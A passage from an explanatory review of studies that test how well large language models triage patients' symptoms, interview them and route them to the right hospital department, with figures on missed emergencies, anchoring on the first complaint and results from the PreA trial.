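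Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) had much better results in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. In August they gave six models 50 vignettes in Chinese about urinary and genital problems, three times each. Half of the vignettes were emergencies. Some included misleading details, such as a relative's mistaken explanation. Only 6 of the 450 responses to emergencies, or 1.3%, failed to recommend immediate emergency care. Five of the six came from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from Kimi 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind ChatGPT, missed no emergencies.

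The test was easier in some ways. It had only three levels of urgency, and many urological emergencies have a striking main symptom, such as being unable to urinate, whereas breathlessness and chest tightness occur in both trivial and fatal illnesses. The urology models had more trouble with the least urgent cases, correctly recommending watching at home in 52% to 88% of them. Overall accuracy was 89%, while a tool that sent everyone to an emergency department would have scored 50%.

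One of Claude's errors resembles ChatGPT Health's failure in the asthma case, in that both tools reserved emergency care for more obvious symptoms. The patient, a 58-year-old with diabetes, had a slight fever, and numbness and swelling between the genitals and anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that destroys tissue and can kill. Claude attributed some of the numbness to nerve damage from diabetes and advised a routine appointment "today or tomorrow". It recommended an emergency department only if the patient developed a higher fever, spreading swelling or substantial pain.

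A response can get the urgency right and still give unsafe advice. For a man whose foreskin was trapped and cutting off the blood supply, Kimi and DeepSeek both recommended emergency care but also explained in detail how to fix the problem by hand. The urologists considered this unsafe because failed attempts could delay treatment. They rated 28 of the 900 responses as dangerous, and a triage score alone would not reflect all of these errors.

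The same model can also give different advice about the same case. The urology study ran each vignette three times. The share of vignettes given the same urgency level every time ranged from 78% for Claude to 96% for Ant Afu, a Chinese health chatbot. Claude missed the emergency in 5 of 75 runs (7%), but those misses affected 3 of the 25 emergency vignettes. A researcher who ran each vignette only once could have overlooked some of them. A patient also gets only one answer and can't know whether another run would give a different one.

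### How the cases and instructions affect the score

A tool can make errors much more often with one kind of patient than it does overall. Heerschap and colleagues found that the LLM working alone under-triaged 13% of patients overall but 26% of the 551 patients with acute neurological complaints. The overall rate is therefore of little use to a hospital that mainly wants a tool to recognize strokes.

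Verily's intake tool under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) in simulated conversations, but the rate depended on the reference standard. When Patwardhan and colleagues settled tied physician votes in favor of the less urgent level instead of the more urgent one, the rate fell to 5.6%, still over the 5% limit. To pass, the upper end of the plausible range for the rate had to be below 5%, which would have required about 11 misses or fewer among the 406 urgent cases.

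It also advised self-care for 18.4% of patients who needed a non-urgent appointment, above the 15% limit. Its over-triage rate was 11.0%, far below the 30% limit, so Verily may be able to make the tool more cautious and still stay within all three limits, although the study did not test that. The tool ran on GPT-5.4-mini, another small model, so a larger one might also do better.

The most alarming result comes from *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), a test with unusual instructions. It gave GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, Japanese vignettes that included six urgent scenarios. The model chose an action that was not urgent enough in almost all of its 1,422 responses to those scenarios. For a patient with a swollen face or lips and throat discomfort, which can mean that the airway is about to close, it most often chose self-care.

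The prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician, and to avoid medical advice. The ten options it could choose from included asking family and searching online, so it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do instead of judging what the patient should do. Harada based the acceptable answers on Japanese literature about emergency care, and no panel of clinicians had checked them. The result shows how badly a weak model can perform with poorly chosen instructions, but it provides very little evidence about current intake tools.

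One of Harada's findings does apply more widely. Reducing the randomness in the model's output raised the average agreement between runs on the urgent scenarios from about 45% to over 90%, but the answers were just as unsafe. The responses also had separate fields for what to do and when to do it, and many combined a mild action with an instruction to act immediately. A study that scored only the timing would have counted these responses as recognizing an emergency, even though a patient who followed the advice would have been treating a closing airway at home.

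## What happens when the patient has to supply the information in conversation?

A vignette already contains the facts a doctor would want, but a real patient has to decide which facts to type and then interpret the reply. Either step can go wrong even if the model's medical knowledge is good enough to produce the right answer.

### The Oxford experiment

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked each to act out up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know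 those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the NHS website. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

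| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and is consistent with the paper's finding that controls had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People who used an LLM were worse at identifying the illness than people who used their usual sources, and no better at choosing where to go. Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than they needed.

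For triage, the level of care matters more than the name of the illness, and the models had less potential to help participants choose it. On their own, the models chose correctly 56% of the time on average, so participants who followed them perfectly would have gained only about 13 percentage points. Llama 3 alone was more accurate than its users, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. With 600 answers per group, the experiment could also have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

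Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, said in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, advised patients in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* not to use publicly available LLMs for triage. But the control group chose the wrong level of care about as often as the people using LLMs. The experiment gives people little reason to expect an LLM to improve their triage decisions, but it doesn't show that a search engine would be safer.

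### Where the information was lost

The models named at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. The average success rate was 95% when a model had the whole scenario. It fell by roughly 26 percentage points, to 69%, in conversation, and by roughly another 35 points, to about a third, in the participants' final answers.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or on their own initiative, but the other nine did not. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would routinely ask about. The researchers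 recorded whether participants had supplied enough information but not whether the model had asked for it, so the study doesn't show how often the models failed to ask.

The most worrying example involved the bleed around the brain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly sent that person to emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency between two very similar messages, but GPT-4o also failed to ask the second person whether the headache had come on suddenly, which is one of the main signs of such a bleed. The advice was poor even without that detail, because the three symptoms can also indicate meningitis.

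The models also misinterpreted what participants told them. In two of the 30 conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. One conversation included part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Participants sometimes narrowed the answer themselves, for example by asking whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Others corrected the model's mistakes, including one who reached the right conclusion after correcting Llama 3's misreading of a kidney stone case.

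Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some of this loss may be an artifact of the experiment. A person paid £2.25 to act out a case has little reason to list every possibility, and someone who lists one condition has fewer chances of a match than a model that lists several. The researchers also didn't trace the level of care through the conversations in the same way, so the figures don't show how often a model recommended the right level and the participant chose a different one.

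### How far the result applies to intake tools

Real patients could do better or worse than the participants, who were not ill. The participants felt no pain or fear, and they couldn't answer questions their script didn't cover. But they had every relevant fact in writing, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or never have noticed it.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on vignettes. Bean and colleagues expected this improvement but were unsure whether users would benefit, because the extra knowledge might only widen the gap between what a model can do and what its users get from it.

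The bigger difference from an intake tool is that nobody had instructed these chatbots to lead an interview. The Oxford set-up let the models ask questions, unlike the prompts in the ChatGPT Health study, but the conversations still left out information. Letting a model ask questions is evidently not enough to ensure that it gets the information it needs.

### When the tool leads the interview

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, comes close to repeating the experiment with a tool that asks questions. It randomly assigned Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two worked through the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their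 own questions.

Afterwards, 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, and physicians reviewed 517 of those cases. The chatbot counted as right if that diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. The interviewing versions that followed the standard topics were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. For diagnosis, at least, interviewing the user seems to matter more than letting the model choose the questions.

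The true benefit may be larger, because before the review the researchers removed conversations with too little information for any medical assessment, and the user-led version probably produced more of those. But the reported diagnoses came from only 9% of participants and may be wrong. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of conditions but did not test whether the chatbot recommended the right level of care or whether participants understood the answer, which is where the Oxford participants' performance dropped most.

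People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions before getting an answer. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health concerns with an ordinary chatbot and with one designed to ask for missing details. They rated the second as more helpful and more relevant to their situation, but the study did not measure whether its answers were more accurate.

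A long interview can also drive patients away. Infermedica's Symptomate now offers its probability engine in two forms, a fixed-choice questionnaire and a conversation with an LLM. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared 116,890 completed interviews:

| | Questionnaire | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of symptoms and risk factors collected | 32 | 36 |
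| Median length | 4 min 25 s | 8 min 21 s |
| People who finished after starting | 73% | 54% |
| Reported a stressful situation | 1.0% | 13.3% |
| Intended to follow advice to go to an emergency room | 10.5% | 23.7% |

The researchers work for Infermedica, and users chose between the conversation and the questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The conversation also included an open question about recent changes in the patient's life, which probably explains most of the difference in reported stress. The last row covers only people who answered a survey at the end, 31% of those who finished the conversation and 6% of those who finished the questionnaire. Even so, about three-quarters of the people in the conversation group whom the tool advised to go to an emergency room did not say they would go.

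With free text, the LLM has to translate the patient's words into entries on the engine's list, which introduces errors that a questionnaire avoids. In a preliminary company check of 2,500 messages, only 73% of the entries it extracted were right. The conversation still performed about as well as the questionnaire on 120 vignettes, so many of these errors may not change the advice.

### Counting the questions a model misses

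Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, built a test that counts missing information. They turned 4,041 emergency department records into simulated patients and divided each record into three parts. The model acting as the triage clinician can see what would be available at the start, such as age and vital signs. The simulated patient has facts to disclose in conversation, such as the main complaint, the level of pain and regular medicines. Later events are hidden from both. The model gets up to ten rounds of question and answer, and a checking program matches every disclosure to an entry in the record. Any fact the patient has not disclosed by the end counts as missing.

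The researchers tested eleven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Each had drawn out about 19% of the facts after two rounds and 53% after six. After ten rounds, the totals ranged from 58% to 68%. The more successful models tended to combine specific questions about symptoms with open ones that let the patient raise something new.

The missing third overstates how much important information is lost, because the count gives a forgotten vitamin pill the same weight as a forgotten blood thinner. Medicines make up about two-thirds of the facts in the main categories that only the patient can supply. In the conversations that the researchers generated to build the test, ten rounds brought out 66% of all the facts but 86% of those they considered important for triage, which still left about one important fact in seven undisclosed.

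In a second test, every model read the same finished conversations and assigned a level on the five-point Emergency Severity Index. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Facts drawn out in ten rounds | Patients rated less urgent than in the hospital record |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 41.3% |

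GLM-4.7-Flash collected the most information of the eleven models but also under-triaged the most patients. Skill at interviewing evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about urgency, so a hospital would have to test both. The under-triage rates include errors of only one level, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer large errors than several of the others. Those two were also less confident when they rated a very urgent patient as non-urgent than when they were right, which could help a tool decide when to call in a human. Most of the other models with enough such errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct ratings.

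Real patients would probably disclose less than the simulated ones. When the Oxford researchers repeated their experiment with an LLM playing the participants, the simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for people. They chose the right level of care 57% of the time, also more often than people did. Their scores on individual scenarios barely predicted people's scores, so developers can't use them to find the cases that real patients will have trouble with.

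### Anchoring on the first complaint

A tool can also collect the crucial fact and fail to act on it. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* by stopping conversations between a triage nurse and a patient at five points and asking a model for an urgency level each time. The first stop came after four utterances, when the patient had stated the main complaint, and the last came at the end of the conversation. They used 425 simulated conversations and 50 written by emergency clinicians. The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, two versions of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5.

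The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with larger errors counting more heavily. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given a complete written record. They all scored lower at every stopping point when given the conversations, and they generally did no better at the end than after the first four utterances.

To find the cause, the researchers deleted or moved parts of the conversations. Deleting the opening lowered the scores at every later stopping point. When they moved the opening to the end, the scores recovered once the model reached it. Deleting utterances from the first half of the remaining conversation made almost no difference. The models' ratings depended mainly on the opening complaint, wherever it appeared.

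The models had detected the later details. When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list red flags from the rest of the conversation, the two agreed on an average of 3.8 in the most urgent simulated cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But in the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability of the correct urgency level typically fell as the conversation went on, to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value.

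In another test, on 50 of the simulated conversations, the models and three emergency clinicians could each decide when they had read enough to choose a level. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, the larger Gemma, scored 0.30, GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 and Claude 0.22. The gap is large, but its exact size may not hold elsewhere, because physicians rarely agree so closely on triage, as the split votes in Verily's study showed.

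The models read someone else's conversations, so a model that asks its own questions might make better use of the answers. The main test ran without the models' extended reasoning, but switching it on helped only one small model, and only slightly. The Emergency Severity Index is also an imperfect measure for a tool patients use at home, because its lower levels depend on how many tests and treatments a hospital expects to provide.

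Anchoring is especially dangerous for patients whose first complaint is misleading, like the man with indigestion. A model anchored on the indigestion could ask about his arm, record the answer accurately in its summary and still offer him a routine appointment.

### How much better questioning could recover

A rough estimate from the Oxford figures suggests that better questions alone would have brought LLM users about level with the control group, who searched the web. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition about half as often as the models' replies did. If perfect questioning had raised the models' rate in conversation from 69% to the 95% they achieved with the full scenario, and the participants' rate had stayed at half the models' rate, about 46% of final answers would have included a relevant condition, compared with 47% in the control group.

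An intake tool might do better than that because it can give the patient a single instruction, such as "call an ambulance now", instead of two or three possible conditions. The patient then has less to misinterpret. None of these studies tested this directly. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to such a tool or to their usual sources and recording the level of care they chose.

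The tool also has to change its advice when a late answer calls for it. Fixed red-flag rules could help, since they apply whether the patient mentions a symptom in the first message or the tenth. But Claude and GPT-5.5 found an average of nearly two red flags per case even at the least urgent level, so a single red flag could not be enough to send someone to hospital. The rules would have to depend on combinations of symptoms, which clinicians would again have to choose in advance.

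## Can they pick the right specialist?

Choosing a specialty differs from judging urgency because a large hospital may have dozens of departments, with no order among them. Urgency scales have only a few ordered levels, so a researcher can say whether a tool was too cautious or not cautious enough, and by how much.

Several departments may also be acceptable for the same patient. If the man with indigestion felt it only when climbing stairs, which suggests angina, a cardiologist would be a good choice, but a general internist could also examine him and order heart tests. Even a gastroenterologist might suspect a heart problem and refer him on.

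A wrong choice therefore usually means a delay and a second visit for the patient, but it can be more serious. *Risk factors for mis-triage between medical and surgical causes in emergency patients* looked at people with abdominal pain not caused by injury. Staff sent 8.02% of them to the wrong department, either medical instead of surgical or the reverse. In 58.1% of those errors, or nearly 5 in every 100 patients, someone with a surgical disease was sent to a medical department.

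### Who usually makes the choice

In many Western countries, a primary care doctor assesses the patient first and arranges any referral, so an intake tool there can often leave the choice of specialty to that doctor. Hartford's PatientGPT, for example, can direct people to their own primary care doctor but not to a specialist.

In some specialties, doctors' referrals are an undemanding standard to compare these tools against. *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology* found more than a third of the referrals it examined inadequate, and it cites earlier studies that put inappropriate specialist referrals at 20% to 50%. Not all of these referrals went to the wrong specialty, since the definitions vary and administrative problems account for some cases.

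Chinese patients can bypass primary care and book a department at a large hospital themselves. Even a toothache can mean choosing between several departments. According to *场景森林｜坪山看牙新体验 AI导诊让服务更贴心* (邱, 2026), more than a thousand patients a year cancel at a dental hospital in Shenzhen because they booked the wrong department. Some find out only when they see the dentist, and by then the right department has no appointments left.

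A women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou recorded 12,810 wrong registrations in six months of 2018 (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2019, *The Use of Smartphone-Based Triage*). That was only 0.68% of its visits. The true rate may be higher if some patients stayed with a department that wasn't the best one for them.

### Xinhua Hospital's system

Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai built a tool that chooses among its 79 subspecialty departments without using an LLM. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Evolution of the “Internet Plus Health Care” Mode Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They started with the records of 1,178,694 outpatient visits in 2021 and removed those of little use for training, such as vision tests and repeat prescriptions, which left 395,790. They added 500 sets of online medical dialogues so that the system could learn how patients describe symptoms in everyday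 language.

The system is based on BERT, an earlier type of language model that can classify text but can't hold a conversation. It finds the symptoms and body parts in the patient's description, converts them into standard medical terms, and combines those terms with the patient's age and sex to recommend departments. If the man types that his stomach feels tight on the stairs, the system should pick out the tightness and the stomach. But it could easily miss the mention of stairs, the best clue to angina, because stairs are neither a symptom nor a body part.

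Doctors' records also listed more symptoms than patients volunteered, typically four rather than one. To imitate patients, the researchers randomly deleted symptoms from records and trained a version of the system on them. On shortened records it had not seen before, its first choice of department was right 76% of the time, and its top three included the right one 89% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the 89% as the system's "accuracy".

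In early 2023, Yang and colleagues compared the system with triage nurses on 306 patients. GPs who didn't know the source of each recommendation judged whether the department was right. They approved 91.53% of the system's recommendations and 98.03% of the nurses'. The gap was smaller for first choices alone, at 90.49% for the system and 92.13% for the nurses. But the system named more of the departments that the GPs considered suitable than the nurses did.

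The 91.53% is a poor measure of how well the system chooses among 79 subspecialties, because the GPs named only main departments, such as pediatrics, and the researchers counted any subspecialty within the right main department as correct. Just over half of the patients were children, and Xinhua has 19 pediatric subspecialties. If the GPs wrote "pediatrics", the system could have picked any of the 19 and been marked correct.

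The study didn't test the system on patients' own words either. The nurses spoke to the patients directly, but staff rephrased each complaint before entering it into the system. Rephrasing may have removed useful details, or the vague or misleading wording that makes it difficult to choose a specialist.

### LLMs with information from clinicians

*Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 264 scenarios covering 33 departments. Physicians created the scenarios by editing published Chinese case reports to resemble what a patient might say at registration. GPT-4o had to recommend one department for each scenario, and two physicians decided whether its choice was acceptable. GPT-4o scored 92.63%.

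The reviewing physicians attributed 43.42% of the errors to over-reliance on the patient's medical history. For example, GPT-4o chose gastrointestinal surgery for a patient who had drowsiness and hallucinations before falling asleep, and a history of cancer near the top of the stomach. An intake tool could make the same mistake with the man on the stairs if his record mentioned an old stomach ulcer.

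But a tool that ignored a patient's medical history would make other mistakes. 李 and 乐 report that a patient in Hangzhou had gone from department to department for a year with head and neck pain. A hospital's LLM guide sent her to neurology based on her throbbing pain, sensitivity to light and history of high blood pressure, and a doctor there found warning signs of a minor stroke. The hospital presumably chose this case because it went well, but it shows why these tools should use the history.

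GPT-4o was least accurate in dermatology, at 79.57%, probably because it had only a written description of what a doctor would look at. It was right every time in ophthalmology. These differences are less certain than they look, because the paper's percentages for nine departments imply at least 310 scenarios, more than the 264 reported.

*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,000 real emergency department cases, asking for the urgency level, three suitable specialties and a diagnosis. Given the symptoms and basic patient details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct specialty for 88.05% of patients. Adding vital signs such as heart rate and temperature raised this only to 88.55%.

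The hospital records didn't say which specialist each patient should have seen, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an answer key from the diagnoses made by the time of discharge. The same model came first in the test, so it was scored against its own answers. Four clinicians checked a subset of the answer key and, on average, rated 81.5% of the answers fully correct and 97% at least acceptable. One clinician rejected 9%, while the other three rejected 1% or less. The test's "general user" setting is meant to represent a patient at home, but its symptom descriptions came from physicians' notes.

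The largest test, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), used 39,375 patients at an emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. Seven LLMs received each patient's age and symptoms, as recorded by a triage physician, along with any vital signs. They chose among 15 destinations, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the physician's. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 67.1% correct.

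Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because a few departments receive many of the patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance. Claude's kappa was 0.619, or 62% of the possible improvement, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 14% agreement.

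Two of the 15 destinations, the "shock room" for critically ill patients and "fast track" for minor problems, are based on urgency rather than specialty, so the models had to judge both in a single answer. They did badly on these two destinations, and Claude sent many of the patients to internal medicine instead. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed patients and wrongly sent ones, Claude got 0.19 for the shock room and 0.24 for fast track, compared with 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for pediatrics. It got only 0.02 for orthopedics, but the hospital has no dedicated orthopedics department and treats few such cases.

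Claude's 67.1% also leaves out unusable answers, such as clinics that don't exist. DeepSeek came second with 66.8%, but 9.6% of its answers were unusable. If unusable answers count as wrong, DeepSeek's score falls to about 60% and Claude's to about 65%.

### Referral as a series of questions

In all of these tests, the model had to choose using only the information it was given. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could choose better by asking questions.

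One study used 612 finished conversations between real patients and an AI system that a hospital service had used for referrals. GPT-4o had cleaned up the language, and the researchers had excluded cases on which two physicians disagreed. GPT-5 chose the correct department out of 35 about 80% of the time. A BERT classifier scored 76%, so the LLM had only a small advantage when it didn't have to question the patient itself.

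For the second test, GPT-4o played patients based on 860 medical records. Each model named a department at the start and again after each of five exchanges. These are some of the results for a hospital with 45 departments:

| Model | Right before any questions | Right after five exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 62.1% | 40.6% |

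Asking questions helped the stronger models but made some others worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that LLMs outperform older classifiers when they can ask questions, but this test didn't include BERT because it can't ask any.

They also used entropy to measure how uncertain each model was. If a model gives each department d a probability p(d), its entropy is −Σ p(d) log p(d), which is zero when one department has a probability of 1 and highest when all are equally likely. The drop in entropy after an answer is the information gain.

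Suppose a model gives the man a 25% chance of belonging in each of four departments, which is an entropy of 2 bits. Asked when the discomfort comes on, he says only on the stairs. If the model moves to 85% for cardiology and 5% for each of the others, its entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, a gain of 1.15. Moving to 85% for gastroenterology instead would produce exactly the same gain, because entropy measures the model's confidence, not its accuracy. GPT-3.5's entropy fell sharply during the conversations while its accuracy barely improved. A tool that stops asking questions once its entropy is low could therefore stop too early, with the wrong department.

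Six people also tried the task on 30 simulated patients. The doctors were right 82% of the time, the nurses 69% and the laypeople 37%. The sample is very small, but it suggests that patients choosing alone have more to gain from a tool than patients who can ask a nurse.

### A system that real patients used

*CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM system that handled 55,856 conversations on a Russian telehealth platform. A fixed program controls the stages of the conversation, and an LLM, GigaChat, writes the questions. Once the system has enough information, the LLM lists possible diagnoses and picks a specialist for each. In one example, it suggests that a patient with pain at the back of the head see a general practitioner for a headache that starts in the neck and a neurologist for wear in the neck joints.

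The first specialist suggested matched the judgement of medical experts about 77% of the time, and the top three included 96% of the experts' choices. According to the abstract, this surpasses human performance, but the main text includes no test of human referrers on the same conversations.

CLARITY was much worse at spotting emergencies, and its separate detector caught only 49% of them. The platform set the detector to raise few false alarms because a doctor has to review each alert. About 7% of conversations involve a real emergency, so the detector would miss about 36 of the 70 emergencies in 1,000 conversations. All users also see a standard red-flag questionnaire, which may catch some of the emergencies the detector misses.

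### Why the scores can't be ranked

| Test | Source of the information | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Case reports edited by physicians | Two physicians found the department acceptable | 92.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, Xinhua's system | Patients' complaints, rephrased by staff | The recommendation fell within a main department the GPs named | 91.5% |
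| Gaber and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Physicians' notes | At least one of three specialties matched an LLM's answer | 88.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, finished conversations | Real patients, with the language edited by an LLM | The department matched the one two physicians chose | 79.7% |
| Shaposhnikov and colleagues, CLARITY | Real patients | The first specialist matched the experts' choice | 77% |
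| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5, simulated interviews | An LLM playing patients from their records | The department matched the one two physicians chose | 73.1% |
| Nedos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | Triage physicians' records | The destination matched the physician's choice | 67.1% |

The three highest scores come from the tests with the most lenient marking, so the ranking may have little to do with which system is best. CLARITY would move from fifth place to first if its top three suggestions counted.

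The number of departments matters too. When Liu and colleagues ran the same 860 records with a smaller hospital's list of 25 departments instead of 45, GPT-5's score after five exchanges rose from 73.1% to 81.6%. In these simulated interviews GPT-5 also did much better than Claude and DeepSeek, whereas in the Greek study both versions of GPT-5 did much worse than either of them. The studies used different releases of Claude and DeepSeek, which may explain part of the reversal. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

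Hospitals' own figures are higher still. The Shenzhen dental hospital claims over 95% accuracy for its guide, and the Hangzhou hospital claims 98.7%. A hospital in Nantong claims 98% for a guide that more than 3,000 people use each day, according to 紫牛新闻's *日均使用人数超3000，引导准确率达98%……“通小安”门诊就诊智能体在南通上线* (2026). The Shenzhen and Nantong reports don't state who judged the recommendations, so a buyer can't compare these figures with the studies or with each other.

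### Whether patients reach the right doctor sooner

The best sign that routing tools help comes from an older, simpler tool in Guangzhou. Patients picked their symptoms from a list on their phones, and the app suggested a department. Wrong registrations fell from 0.68% of visits in the six months before launch to 0.12% in the six months after.

The tool probably didn't cause all of that drop. Wrong registrations fell by more than 80%, yet only 9% to 17% of daily visits were booked after the patient used the tool. A drop that large could happen if almost everyone likely to choose wrongly used it, but another change at the hospital may also have contributed. Xie and colleagues did not randomize patients, and they acknowledge that something else may have changed over time.

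The effect at Xinhua was far smaller. In matching five-week periods before and after the launch, cancellations fell from 3.83% to 3.53% of registrations. There were only about 700 fewer cancellations, but registrations had risen, and the earlier rate would have produced about 1,300 more. People cancel for many reasons besides choosing the wrong department. The hospital also counted only 3,590 users in January 2023. If use was similar during the five weeks, the tool could have prevented all 1,300 only if more than a quarter of its users would otherwise have cancelled, which seems unlikely. In Hangzhou, the hospital says wrong bookings have fallen by more than 60% since it launched its LLM guide in 2023.

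Waiting times are harder to link to the choice of department. Waits at a children's hospital in Shanghai fell from about 21 minutes to 12 after it introduced AI tools (高, 叶 and colleagues, 2026, *基于人工智能的儿童专科医院门诊精准交互模式的构建与实践*). The researchers attribute the drop to the software that takes a patient's history before the visit. That kind of preparation, which is also the purpose of a chatbot called PreA, can save time even if the patient chose the department without help.

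A fall in cancellations also doesn't show how many patients keep an appointment with the wrong specialist and then need another. Patients are transferred between specialists even where doctors control referral. *Today's referral is tomorrow's repeat patient* examined about 470 referrals to medical outpatient clinics at a Danish hospital, and 72 of them came from the hospital's own medical department. Some of these patients will have needed a second specialist anyway, so a study would have to ask the receiving doctor whether the first referral was wrong. CLARITY's researchers did not track what happened to the users, about a third of the total, who went on to book an appointment.

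For patients with private insurance, the tool must also find a specialist their plan covers. This mostly means checking the plan's current list of doctors, as Zocdoc's booking service does. A tool can choose the right specialty and still fail at this step, which none of the accuracy scores above include. A tool that ranks doctors by price and availability should choose the specialty first, or convenience and the operator's own interests could decide it.

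## What have studies with real patients found?

The most detailed results from real patients come from two studies, one in western China and one in Boston. In both, patients already had an appointment when they opened the chat, so the studies can show whether an AI interview helps the patient and doctor at that appointment, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a tool can determine who needs to be seen, how soon, or by whom.

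### The PreA trial

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that runs on one of OpenAI's smaller models. PreA interviews the patient by voice or text, usually in about nine exchanges. It then writes a report for the specialist that includes the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests.

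Between February and April 2025, research staff approached people in the waiting rooms of two teaching hospitals. They randomly assigned participants to use PreA alone, use it with an assistant's help, or go straight to the specialist as usual. The analysis covers 2,069 participants, about a fifth of whom were relatives or carers, and 111 specialists in 24 fields.

Every patient was already due to see one of those specialists, so PreA did not decide whether to refer them or where. It did some of the other work that a primary care doctor would do before a referral. If the man whose "indigestion" comes on when he climbs stairs had booked a gastroenterologist, PreA might have warned the gastroenterologist about angina, but it would not have sent the man to a cardiologist instead. The trial's outcomes did not include whether patients were seeing the right kind of doctor, so it adds no evidence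 on how accurately LLMs choose a department.

These are the main results, with all ratings out of 5:

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Specialist's rating of how much the report helped | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patient's rating of how easy it was to communicate | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patient's rating of the doctor's attentiveness | 3.87 | 3.36 |
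| Patient's overall satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 |

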